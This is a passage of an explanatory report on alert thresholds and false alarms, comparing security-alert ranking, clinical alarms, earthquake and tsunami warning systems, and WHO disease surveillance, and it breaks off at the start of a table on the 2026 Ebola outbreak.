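In one data set, 44 of 9,186 alerts came from an attack. An analyst who could read only the top-ranked tenth would have found 43 of them with the combined score and about 29 with severity alone. Even with the combined score, about 95% of the alerts the analyst read would have been false. In another data set, 51 of 1,819 alerts were true, and the analyst would have found 50 with the combined score and about eight with severity alone. Ranking by rarity alone did no better than chance, probably because many attacks trigger the same rule over and over.

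The last row of the table shows a serious limitation. The best version looks at alerts both before and after the one it is scoring, so it has to wait about half an hour. A version that scored alerts immediately did only slightly better than the official severity ratings. Seven of the eight data sets came from test networks with simulated users, although the one from a real company was among the easiest to rank. An attacker who knew about the method could try to evade it by leaving long gaps between steps. The researchers measured how many false alerts the method would spare analysts, but they did not test it with analysts or measure how tired the analysts became.

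### Remedies and what they can hide

Alerts with the same cause can go to staff as one item. In the West African study, 258 of the 315 alerts came from a single fault in how the software combined radar data with aircraft's own position signals, which made it report aircraft that were not there. Grouping these alerts would show that one repair could remove 82% of the total, although the researchers did not measure the effect of a repair. But staff who dismiss a group may also dismiss a real conflict that looks like the rest.

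*AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company where most systems produce at least 200 alerts a minute about technical failures rather than attacks. In tests on four services, a filter removed 94.8% of the alerts. The filter adds an artificial alert every minute and learns which real alerts keep appearing alongside it, since those are probably constant noise. But a serious fault that never goes away would produce the same pattern. The project also used AI to propose improvements to 1,174 alert rules, and the company's engineers accepted only 375.

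One medical centre found that its staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. It withdrew the system and brought it back with narrower criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept the rest. These figures don't show whether the new criteria kept the four or so significant alerts per admission, which is the important question.

**Silenced alerts that return.** Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended that a suppressed alert come back automatically when further criteria are met. This would address cases like the silenced blood pressure alarm, but they did not test it. The criteria would still have to cover the way the patient or aircraft gets into trouble.

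Cross-checks have the clearest evidence of any remedy. In the chemical-plant experiments, a quick, reliable check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect in students who were not overloaded. But a check that gives the wrong answer can lead people to dismiss a true signal more confidently than they would have without it.

Graded alerts, which show how likely the danger is, have had mixed results. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which such alerts improved decisions when people had no other information. Colcombe's dissertation on cockpit alerts found that they did not make up for the drawbacks of a threshold set too low. A true signal that starts at the lowest grade may also stay there unread.

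*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021) reports that intensive-care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm and dealing with its cause. For more than half of the alarms, nurses still responded late or did no more than silence them.

None of these studies tested whether rotating staff through the alarm queue helps. A fresh analyst should be less tired and less used to a particular false alarm. But they also know less about what is normal, and a slow trend can be missed if three people in turn each see one small sign and dismiss it.

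A team can limit the number of alerts each person receives to what they can examine properly, and send them only the highest-ranked ones. At ten minutes per alert, that is 48 in an eight-hour shift. The top-tenth results suggest that this can work, but they come only from recorded data. A fixed limit is least suitable in a crisis, when true alerts may arrive faster than the limit allows.

The obvious safeguard is to check a random sample of the alerts that fall outside the budget, but the sample must be large to be informative. In the data set with 44 true alerts, a budget of one tenth would leave about 8,270 unread. If an analyst sampled 300 of these and found no true alerts, up to 1% of the unread alerts could still be true by the rule of three. That would be about 83 alerts, nearly twice the 44 in the whole data set.

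## Earthquake and tsunami warnings: speed against certainty

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and send an alert that may reach people seconds before the strong shaking does. That leaves no time to look into the alarm before acting on it, as a nurse or a security analyst usually can. Scientists and emergency managers discuss most public warnings before they go out, but nobody has time to approve an earthquake alert first, as Minson, Baltay and colleagues point out in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (2019). Officials therefore have to set the alert threshold in advance, and software applies it.

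### From the first waves to the alert

An earthquake sends out mainly P-waves, which shake the ground weakly, and S-waves, which do the damage. P-waves travel at about 7 km a second and S-waves at about 4 km a second, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA), which runs Japan's national warning system. Seismometers near the source detect the P-waves, and an electronic warning can then reach places farther away before the S-waves arrive.

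ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) warning system for California, Oregon and Washington, works in four steps (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025, *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*). First, at least four stations must detect P-waves. Second, an algorithm estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude from the first few seconds of those waves. Another algorithm then tracks the fault as it breaks, and another uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved, though it contributes only in large earthquakes. Third, equations use the magnitude and location to predict the shaking at each distance. Fourth, if the predictions meet set criteria, ShakeAlert publishes a message, which its partners send to phones or use to slow trains.

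Where stations are dense, the first message usually goes out 4–6 seconds after the earthquake begins, and many phones receive it within another five seconds. If a phone sounds eight seconds after the start, the S-waves have already travelled 32 km, so people closer than that get no warning, while people 100 km away get 17 seconds. Dropping to the floor, taking cover and holding on takes 5–15 seconds, so people must be at least 52–92 km away to finish in time. Each further second spent on checking adds 4 km to the radius of the area that gets no warning.

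Magnitude describes the whole earthquake, and intensity describes the shaking at one place. The United States uses the Modified Mercalli scale (MMI), on which III is weak, IV is light and VI is strong. Japan has its own scale, from 0 to 7. The current triggers below come from McGuire and colleagues, JMA and the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*.

| Alert | Magnitude | Predicted shaking |
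|---|---|---|
| MyShake phone app (US) | 4.5 or more | MMI III or more |
| Android, silent notice (US) | 4.5 or more | MMI III or more |
| Android, loud alarm (US) | 4.5 or more | MMI V or more |
| Wireless Emergency Alert to all phones (US) | 5.0 or more | MMI IV or more |
| Public warning (Japan) | No minimum | 5-lower or more somewhere; sent to areas expecting 4 or more |
| Forecast for specialist users (Japan) | 3.5 or more, or the shaking in the next column | 3 or more |

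Since 2023, a forecast of strong long-period shaking, the slow swaying that affects tall buildings, has also been able to trigger Japan's public warning. JMA's trigger of 5-lower corresponds to roughly MMI VI or VII, so Japan requires a prediction of much stronger shaking than the American systems do. But it needs data from fewer stations. Two are enough for a public warning, and one can be enough for a forecast to specialists.

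Because American thresholds are low, many people get an alert and feel little. The threshold worked as designed after an earthquake near Mendocino in June 2026, when, according to KRCB, at least 657,000 people received a MyShake alert, some as far away as Oakland.

### The case for alerting at weak shaking

Minson and colleagues examined how accurate a warning system could be if it had an earthquake's final size and position the moment the earthquake started. They tested this idealized system on simulated catalogues, including one of 10 million earthquakes spread across California. The system would still make mistakes, because the shaking at any given spot typically differs from the best estimate by a factor of about two.

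Suppose a user suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of the strength of gravity. Alerting this user only when the predicted shaking reaches that level, which amounts to a 50% chance of damage, would miss 72% of the damaging earthquakes. With each step up in magnitude, earthquakes become about ten times rarer, but the shaking only doubles. Earthquakes with predicted shaking below the damaging level are therefore so common that the few that cause damage anyway outnumber those that were predicted to.

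Their formula for how much an alert system saves can be rewritten with the C and L of the cost-loss rule. If H is again the hit rate and S is the share of alerts that came true, the share of preventable loss that the user avoids is

H × [1 − (C/L)/S]

The first three columns below are their results for the 20% damage level, and the last three apply the formula to users with different stakes.

| Alert when the chance of damage reaches | Damaging earthquakes caught | False-alarm ratio | Loss avoided if L = 100C | If L = 5C | If L = 2C |
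|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |

The L = 100C column roughly fits someone who only has to crouch under a desk. That person gains most from the lowest threshold, even though seven alerts in ten are false. Lowering the threshold to 5% would raise the saving to 80%, but 79% of alerts would be false. Minson and colleagues give the example of a printer who spends $200 to stop the presses and prevent $1,000 of damage, which matches the L = 5C column. The printer gains only a little from alerting at 10% instead of 50%. For a user whose precautions cost half as much as the damage, the low threshold is worse than having no system. A nuclear plant may be in that position, since an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

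A lower threshold also gives users more warning time, because the predicted shaking reaches a low level sooner than a high one. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found in *The limits of earthquake early warning* that users who accept alerts for weaker shaking get longer warnings on average. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore shortens warnings and increases misses.

The false alarms are few in absolute numbers. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* puts them at about four a decade for a user who wants an excellent chance of being warned of earthquakes that happen twice a decade. Sarah Minson called that "a small price to pay". The calculation assumes that people act on the tenth alert as readily as on the first. Most of the evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from storms, and McGuire and colleagues say that the effects of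 over-alerting are not yet well understood for earthquakes. Four interruptions of a few seconds each in ten years seem unlikely to make people ignore alerts, but no study has shown that they don't.

ShakeAlert's history supports the low threshold. Its developers first focused on matching the official record of small and moderate earthquakes, which made false alarms very rare and allowed public alerts to begin in 2019. That July, two large earthquakes struck near Ridgecrest, California. In the first, a magnitude 6.4, the system gave no significant warning at the places with strong shaking where seismometers recorded the timing. In the second, a magnitude 7.1, between 25% and 30% of places with MMI VI shaking could have had a usable warning, but none of the places with MMI VII or more could.

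Data delays were partly to blame, but the software also relied too heavily on its fastest algorithm, which used only the first seconds of each signal and could not track the earthquake as it grew. The developers have since added a test that measures how many places with strong shaking would get at least ten seconds of warning. A system could pass that test by alerting large areas for every tremor, so they paired it with another that penalises alerts to places that hardly shake.

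McGuire and colleagues also compared the effects of raising the magnitude and shaking thresholds. Raising the minimum magnitude to about 5.5 would not harm warnings for large earthquakes, but warning times drop sharply if users wait for a prediction of MMI V instead of IV. Operators who want fewer alerts should therefore raise the minimum magnitude and keep the shaking threshold low.

### When the first estimate is wrong

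Earthquake warning systems have to estimate magnitude from a few seconds of data, so their estimates can be wrong. They also sometimes respond to signals that are not earthquakes.

| Alert | First estimate | What had happened | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Bay, August 2016 | Magnitude 9.1 | Noise at one seismometer | Cancelled after 15 seconds |
| Eastern Japan, January 2018 | One strong earthquake | Two modest ones at almost the same moment | Not withdrawn; JMA explained it afterwards |
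| Nevada, December 2025 | Magnitude 5.9 | No earthquake | Cancelled the same morning |
| Sichuan, August 2026 | Magnitude 7.7 | Magnitude 4.7 | Revised to 3.9 within 17 seconds |
| Northern and central Japan, October 2026 | Magnitude 9.9 | Magnitude 6.9, far away | Withdrawn after eight minutes |

The 2016 forecast was meant for specialist users, who accept single-station data in return for speed. Smartphone apps passed it on to the public, according to Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026). In 2018 the public warning itself was wrong. The software combined an earthquake off Ibaraki, on the Pacific coast, and another in Toyama, on the opposite side of the country, into a single large one. Phones sounded across the Tokyo region, where the shaking turned out to be slight. JMA's guide lists near-simultaneous earthquakes as a known weakness of the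 system.

The false Nevada alert of 4 December 2025 met the four-station minimum because five stations had reported shaking. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes three of the false readings to one fault in the communications link with Reno, a fourth to a broken seismometer, and the fifth to local noise in a town. The five readings therefore had only three separate sources, which would have been one short of the minimum if the software had counted them that way. A rule that counts stations cannot detect when several of them share a fault.

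The false alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada went to phones through MyShake, the Wireless Emergency Alert system and the phones' own operating systems. It reached the San Francisco Bay Area, the Sacramento area and eastern California (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *ShakeAlert sends false alarm about magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada, California*). News outlets disagree about how quickly USGS cancelled it. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, reported that this took several minutes, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* reported roughly an hour. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that it was the first "through and through" false alert the system had delivered. In earlier errors, the earthquakes were real but the alerts covered too wide an area.

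Japan's mistaken earthquake alert of 16 October 2026 set off millions of phones, according to CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026). It forecast shaking of 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale, but the strongest shaking recorded was 1. An automatic system cut the power on part of the Tokaido high-speed line. Metropolis Japan reported that this was the first public earthquake warning the Japan Meteorological Agency had ever retracted.

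A month later the agency announced two causes, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. A programming defect let the software calculate the magnitude from one location and predict the shaking from another, and a human error during an update had removed the filter that excluded distant earthquakes. The software sent out the resulting magnitude of 9.9 even though the largest earthquake ever measured was 9.5, in Chile in 1960.

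One defence against false alarms is to cap the first magnitude estimate. ShakeAlert's fastest algorithm could once return magnitudes up to 10, but now it must stay below 7.5 because four or five seconds of P-waves are too little data to support a higher estimate. The slower algorithms can raise the estimate later.

ShakeAlert's other defence is to alert nobody more than 100 km from the epicentre for the first five seconds after an initial message, because people that far away have time to wait for a better estimate. In 2023, it first estimated an earthquake near Prattville, California, at magnitude 6.4, then lowered the estimate to the correct 5.5 five seconds later. The pause kept an unnecessary alert from reaching Sacramento. In Sichuan, the estimate fell from 7.7 to 6.4 after one second and to 3.7 after two, according to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026). A two-second wait would have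 prevented the panic but extended the zone without warning by 8 km.

The first estimate can also be too low. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in December 2024, ShakeAlert's first estimate came 15 seconds after the earthquake began and put the magnitude at 5.6, according to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (2026). The source was offshore, with few stations nearby. Near the alert threshold, small errors can determine whether people get a warning. According to LAist, an earthquake at Malibu was first estimated at magnitude 5.0, just enough to trigger a Wireless Emergency Alert, and then at 4.7, which would not have triggered one.

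How recipients feel about false and needless alerts is poorly documented. Minson and colleagues found no robust research on what the public wants from earthquake alerts, and they speculated that people might treat needless ones as drills. After the Nevada alert, the loudest reaction was political. California's governor linked the error to federal staff cuts, and the Department of the Interior called the cause "purely technical", according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin. In Japan, people complained on social media about both the alert and its cancellation. These reactions come from people who chose to speak up, so they do not show whether a typical recipient will take cover next time.

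### Tsunamis: from magnitude to measured waves

A tsunami crosses the deep ocean at about 700 km an hour. Seismic waves are more than 20 times as fast, so a warning centre detects the earthquake long before any instrument measures the tsunami. It has to base its first decision on the earthquake's magnitude and location, since large, shallow earthquakes under the sea are the most likely to lift the sea floor. According to *Tsunami Information*, the Japan Meteorological Agency issues its first warning about three minutes after the shaking starts, and sometimes after two.

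An earthquake's magnitude and location show only that a tsunami is possible. Two earthquakes of the same size can move very different amounts of water, depending on how the fault slipped. Measurements of the wave itself come later. Deep-ocean buoys relay readings from pressure sensors on the sea floor, which can detect a rise of about a centimetre in the water above them. Tide gauges on the coast confirm that a wave has arrived, but the shape of each harbour distorts the reading, and by then the wave has already hit the coast beside the gauge. A centre can use these data to raise, lower or cancel its warning.

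On 7 May 1986, a magnitude 8.0 earthquake struck the Aleutian Islands, and officials evacuated the Hawaiian coast without deep-ocean measurements of the tsunami. The waves were too small to do damage. The usual estimate of the evacuation's cost is $30 million in lost wages and business, or roughly $90 million in today's money. The episode strengthened the case for deep-ocean sensors. When another large Aleutian earthquake struck in November 2003, a sensor recorded a wave of about 2 cm and the warning centre cancelled its warning. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, estimated that this saved Hawaii a $68 million evacuation.

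People often say that three-quarters of Hawaii's tsunami warnings have been false. This false-alarm ratio comes from a NOAA count that classed 15 of the 20 warnings since 1946 as false because the tsunami that arrived was too weak to cause damage. The earthquakes were real and most had moved some water, so many of these cases are closer to a low-probability warning or a near miss than to the siren in Carnation. The count also covers warnings for the Pacific generally, from the years before deep-ocean sensors were in regular use, so it is a poor description of Hawaii today. With only 20 warnings, the underlying ratio could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

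Even with a 75% false alarm rate, the warnings may have been worth it. If every evacuation cost as much as the one in 1986, four evacuations, three of them false alarms, would cost about $360 million in today's money. American agencies commonly value a prevented death at about $13 million, so the evacuations would be worth their cost if they prevented 28 deaths. The 1960 tsunami killed 61 people in the Hawaiian town of Hilo, although sirens had sounded hours before.

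Misses have done far more harm than false alarms. On 11 March 2011 the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake off north-eastern Japan. It had put the magnitude at 7.9, because its quick method could not register anything much above 8. The true magnitude was 9.0, so the earthquake released about 45 times as much energy as the estimate implied. The warning forecast waves of 6 m for Miyagi prefecture and 3 m for Iwate and Fukushima. Offshore instruments then recorded a much larger wave, and 28 minutes after the earthquake the agency raised the forecast for Miyagi to 10 m or more. The revision came too late for many people. Some had already decided that their sea wall was high enough, and power cuts kept others from hearing the new forecast. Nearly 20,000 people died or went missing.

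JMA has since changed its initial warning for earthquakes that may be of magnitude 8 or more. It now bases that warning on the largest magnitude it has defined in advance for the area, instead of waiting for the exact size or trusting the quick estimate. The first warning is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, which is sensible because people who climb to high ground needlessly lose only an afternoon.

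Chile made the opposite mistake in 2010. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast before dawn on 27 February. The navy's oceanographic service issued a tsunami alert but cancelled it little more than an hour later, when communications were down and it had few readings from the coast. The government told the public there was no danger, but large waves kept arriving for hours. The tsunami killed more than 100 people, though it is hard to say how many died after the all-clear. Prosecutors later pursued officials over the deaths.

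The July 2025 earthquake off Kamchatka also had a magnitude of 8.8, but early estimates were about 8.0. JMA first issued an advisory for waves of up to 1 m. About an hour later it raised this to a warning for 3 m waves, and officials urged some two million people to leave the coast. The highest wave in Japan was about 1.3 m. Hawaii also evacuated its coast, and the warning centre reduced its warning to an advisory that night, a few hours after the first waves. Cal OES (2026), California's emergency agency, reported no casualties. In Japan a woman died when her car went off a cliff as she fled.

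These alerts were false alarms if judged by damage in Hawaii or Japan, but waves flooded a port near the source, and the earthquake's magnitude was among the highest ever measured. A threshold high enough to prevent alerts for such an earthquake would also have prevented them before some of the worst tsunamis on record. The American authorities seem to have reached the same conclusion. Cal OES notes that the National Weather Service has reworded its tsunami alerts to make them clearer and more urgent but has not changed the criteria for issuing them.

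### Alert early, then revise

All these systems issue an alert on limited evidence and correct it as better evidence comes in. This works best when the better evidence arrives before the harm does. A wave from Kamchatka takes about six hours to reach Hawaii, so a centre there can base its first alert on the earthquake's magnitude and revise it once buoy readings come in. The coast of Miyagi had about half an hour, and people near the epicentre of an earthquake have no time at all. The shorter the interval, the more people depend on the first message, and the stronger the case for having it overestimate the danger rather than underestimate it.

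The cost-loss rule also explains why a team should be slower to cancel than to alert. Suppose moving people off a beach costs 10, keeping them away for another hour costs 1, and a wave that catches them would cost 500. Evacuation is worthwhile once the chance of a dangerous wave passes 2%. After people have moved, the 10 is spent, and keeping them away is worthwhile as long as the chance of such a wave in the next hour is above 0.2%. A 1% chance would therefore be too small to justify starting the evacuation but large enough to justify continuing it. The Chilean service cancelled when it had little information, but a missing reading is weak evidence that the sea is calm, especially when the earthquake may have broken the instruments.

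Cancelling is less dangerous for earthquake alerts, because a false alarm takes up only seconds of people's time and they soon notice that the ground is still. The correction matters more for preserving trust, and it has to reach the same people as the alert. After the Nevada alert, USGS posted on X that there had been no earthquake (post reproduced in 2 News Nevada, 2025) and said that it did not yet know why the alert had gone out. It gave an explanation in January. JMA held two press briefings within five hours of the magnitude 9.9 alert, apologised, and published the cause a month later.

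Some phones announced the cancellation with the same chime as the original warning, so people who had just learned that the danger was over heard what sounded like a warning of a second earthquake. A silent notice would have avoided the fright, but someone crouching under a desk might have missed it. The practical solution is probably a separate sound that people have already heard in drills.

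## Disease surveillance: many weak signals and few declarations

People who watch for outbreaks usually have days or weeks to check a possible sign of one, while earthquake software has to decide within seconds. But the disease spreads while they check. An outbreak that doubles every two weeks grows by nearly two-thirds during a ten-day investigation.

Health agencies look for outbreaks in two main ways. They count cases of known diseases and investigate when a count is unusually high, and they scan news and reports for unusual events of any kind.

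### Counts above the expected range

One of the simplest counting rules comes from the Early Aberration Reporting System, software that the American CDC developed for health departments. Each day it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven days' counts, and flags today's count if it exceeds the mean by more than three standard deviations. Suppose a hospital saw 4, 6, 5, 7, 3, 6 and 4 patients with bloody diarrhoea over the past week. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the threshold is about 9.2, and ten or more patients today would trigger an alert.

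If the software knew the true average and spread, and counts followed a normal curve, they would cross the alert threshold on only about 0.13% of quiet days. But the software has only seven days of counts, too few to measure the spread well, and after an unusually even week it sets the threshold too low. Allowing for this raises the false-alarm rate to about 1.5%. A health department that ran the rule on 20 diseases in each of 50 districts would get about 15 false alerts a day with no outbreaks.

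The rule can also miss an outbreak that grows steadily, because the growing counts raise the baseline. If the last seven days brought 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 patients, the threshold is about 14.5, so 12 patients today would not trigger an alert. Another version of the rule reduces this problem by ignoring the two most recent days. But if the same climb had begun two days earlier, at 3 patients, that version's threshold would be about 12.5, and it would still miss today's 12.

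Some diseases have fixed thresholds tied to specific actions. In the part of sub-Saharan Africa where meningitis epidemics recur, WHO's 2014 guidance sets an alert threshold of three suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week. At that point a district investigates and sends samples to a laboratory. At ten per 100,000 it declares an epidemic and plans vaccination. These levels work because the district has a different task at each one, whereas most Americans never had a different task at each colour of the terrorism alert system.

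Counting rules depend on doctors recognising a disease and laboratories being able to test for it. In Ituri in early May 2026, the official count of Ebola cases was zero because the standard test could not detect the Bundibugyo virus, so no statistical rule would have raised an alert from that count.

### Scanning the news

Event-based surveillance looks for reports of unusual events, such as a cluster of deaths or a hospital closure. ProMED, an email service run by the International Society for Infectious Diseases, has done this since 1994. Specialists read incoming reports, add comments and send them to subscribers. In February 2003 ProMED carried a reader's question about rumoured deaths in Guangzhou, which turned out to be an early sign of SARS. On 30 December 2019 it published a request for information about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan.

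A request for information is a low-level alert. ProMED uses it to tell thousands of specialists that someone has a question, without claiming that an outbreak is under way, so ProMED loses little credibility if the answer is reassuring.

Canada's government set up the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in the late 1990s. Its software collects news in several languages, and its analysts select important items and can alert subscribers around the world, including WHO. WHO's own system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), dates from 2017. It processes hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of public sources, according to WHO, and Health Tech World's *WHO upgrades public health intelligence system* (2025) reports that more than 110 countries use it. WHO is also working on transcribing local radio broadcasts so the system can search them, since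 rural news may never appear online.

WHO now publishes how many items it discards. The figures below come from two issues of WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026).

| Stage | 15–21 June 2026 | 17–23 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw items screened | 666,000 | 604,275 |
| Categorised for detailed assessment | 36 | 31 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 33 | 30 |
| Escalated for action | 23 | 21 |
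| New events verified | 4 | 2 |

About one raw item in 19,000 reached detailed assessment, and about two-thirds of those were escalated. Nearly all rejection therefore happens before detailed assessment, and the threshold there matters far more than the later ones. The search is wide. The June list in WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) includes a missing radioactive source, contaminated infant formula and a mass death of seals from avian influenza.

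*Data for Global Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence* (Fitzner, 2025) gives monthly figures for each stage of WHO's screening. WHO retrieved 9 million pieces of information a month, scanned 60,000 signals, found about 1,000 of them relevant, highlighted 40 events and verified 35. Events are therefore usually real by the time WHO highlights them, which is reassuring for the people who receive the reports but may also mean that the earlier steps are strict. WHO does not publish an estimate of how many discarded items were real outbreaks, and only checking a sample of them could provide one.

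### What governments must report

Nearly every country has agreed to the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how states report outbreaks. Under Annex 2 of the Regulations, a government that learns of an unusual health event asks four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
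4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify WHO. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, it has 24 hours to do so after finishing its assessment. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new subtype of human influenza always requires a report, regardless of the answers.

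The threshold is deliberately low. Countries must report any event that "may" be an international emergency, and WHO at first keeps most of what it learns confidential, so a false alarm should do little harm. Countries can also answer the questions without a laboratory result. When four health workers die of an unknown illness within four days, as happened in Mongbwalu, the event is both serious and unexpected, which already gives two yes answers. WHO heard about the deaths on 5 May, but its first public notice, issued after the laboratory result, described WHO staff as still following up on the official notification with the contact offices in Congo and Uganda.

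Since the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, WHO has been able to act on news reports and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to notify it. It can ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government then has 24 hours to give a first reply.

### The international emergency and the level above it

WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The International Health Regulations set no number of cases or deaths. If the affected country agrees that there is an emergency, the Director-General can declare it and then ask an emergency committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the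 committee must advise on whether to declare one.

WHO made only eight declarations between 2009 and 2024, or one every two years, while Fitzner's figures imply that it verifies about 400 events a year. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations to governments, which he can't do without one (American Society of International Law [ASIL], 2024). It also tends to bring money and attention, but it gives WHO no power to compel anyone.

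In 2024 governments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", by adopting the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). The change took effect on 19 September 2025 (Burci, 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). A pandemic emergency is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions. The disease must have spread widely to and within several countries, be overwhelming their health systems, be causing substantial social or economic disruption, and need rapid international action involving the whole of government and society. For the first three, a high risk is enough. PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, calls it "a higher level of alarm" built on the existing procedure.

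The wording "at high risk" lets the Director-General declare a pandemic emergency before the pandemic has arrived. Think Global Health traces the new level to COVID-19, when the Regulations had no definition of a pandemic and governments were slow to respond. So far, the higher level has few additional consequences. Governments adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025, but adoption did not bring it into force. The accompanying resolution, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), only urges them to act voluntarily if a pandemic emergency occurs before the treaty takes effect. The United States rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025, so the new level does not bind it.

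### Too early or too late

Critics have accused WHO of declaring an emergency too readily in 2009 and too slowly in 2014 and 2020. The table lists those cases with the 2026 outbreak.

| Outbreak | First report to WHO | Emergency declared | Delay | Known toll when declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | 12 April | 25 April | 13 days | A few dozen confirmed cases |
| Ebola, West Africa, 2014 | 23 March | 8 August | 138 days | 1,711 cases, 932 deaths |
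| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | About 7,800 confirmed cases, 170 deaths |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda, 2026 | 5 May | 17 May | 12 days | 10 confirmed and 246 suspected cases, 80 suspected deaths |

During the 2009 influenza outbreak, WHO's emergency declaration in April caused less trouble than its move to phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June. Phase 6 was the top of a separate six-phase scale for influenza, which measured how far a virus had spread but not how severe it was. Some governments had contracts with vaccine makers that took effect at phase 6, so the move set off large purchases for what proved to be a mostly mild disease. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and governments of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason.

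Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written a study of the 1976 swine flu campaign, chaired WHO's official review of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which reported in 2011. It found no evidence that drug companies had influenced the decision to declare a pandemic. It criticised WHO for needlessly complex pandemic phases, for not measuring severity consistently and for keeping the names of its emergency committee secret during the event. It also warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic. Later research estimated that the virus killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. That death toll makes "false alarm" a poor description, although the response was larger than a mild virus needed.

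Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and by late June Médecins Sans Frontières, the charity treating many of the patients, was calling it out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August. The epidemic eventually infected about 28,600 people and killed about 11,300. An independent panel led by Barbara Stocking found in 2015 that there had been "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. Internal emails that the Associated Press published that year showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that the affected countries would see it as a hostile act.

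The panel blamed the threshold, but it also found that WHO lacked the staff, money and culture to run an emergency operation. An earlier declaration would probably have brought help sooner, but the panel could not say how many lives that would have saved.

WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided over whether to declare an emergency. Several members thought it was too early because of the "restrictive and binary nature" of a declaration, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A week later the committee met again and advised a declaration, which the Director-General made on 30 January.

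In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, judged that the outbreak probably already met the criteria on 22 January, eight days before WHO declared an emergency. The panel was more critical of the weeks after the declaration, when most governments waited to see what would happen, and it called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments acted only after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, a word that had no legal standing at the time. If they took nearly six weeks to respond to the declaration, the eight days before it can explain only a small part of the delay.

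### Canada's missing alerts

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) sent no international alert about COVID-19. It had sent its last alert on 24 May 2019 and, according to The Globe and Mail's 2020 investigation, went more than 400 days without sending another. Analysts could once issue alerts themselves, but managers at the Public Health Agency of Canada began requiring senior approval, and alerts became less frequent and then stopped.

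The approval step raised the threshold for alerts without anyone setting a new one. Each alert now meant extra work and delay for the analyst who proposed it. A senior official who approved a false alarm would have to answer for it, while few people would notice an alert that never went out. These incentives should reduce the number of alerts even if nobody wants fewer.

An independent review appointed by the government, completed in 2021, found that GPHIN had kept monitoring. Its analysts picked up the first news reports of the Wuhan pneumonia on the night of 30 December 2019 and promptly told senior management, but nobody sent an alert to GPHIN's international subscribers. The reviewers criticised the lack of clear written procedures for alerts and wanted decisions about them to follow agreed criteria. Canada's Auditor General reported the same year that the agency had kept rating the risk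 to Canadians as low until the middle of March 2020.

The missing alert probably made little difference to the pandemic, since ProMED had already published its request and WHO knew about Wuhan on 31 December. It would have mattered more if the other systems had missed the reports too. Scanning systems overlap so that one can catch what another misses, and a system that keeps scanning but sends no alerts outside its own government stops providing that backup without anyone noticing.

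### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The Ituri outbreak appears to have begun before its first known case. On 20 May, five days after laboratory confirmation, WHO said that it had probably started about two months earlier (Reuters, 2026), so the "four-week detection gap" in WHO's first notice was likely too short. In *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) reviewed reports from March and April by their own scanning service, BEACON, and found four events in the region that looked like haemorrhagic fever, the group of illnesses that includes Ebola.

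| Reported | Place | Sign | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
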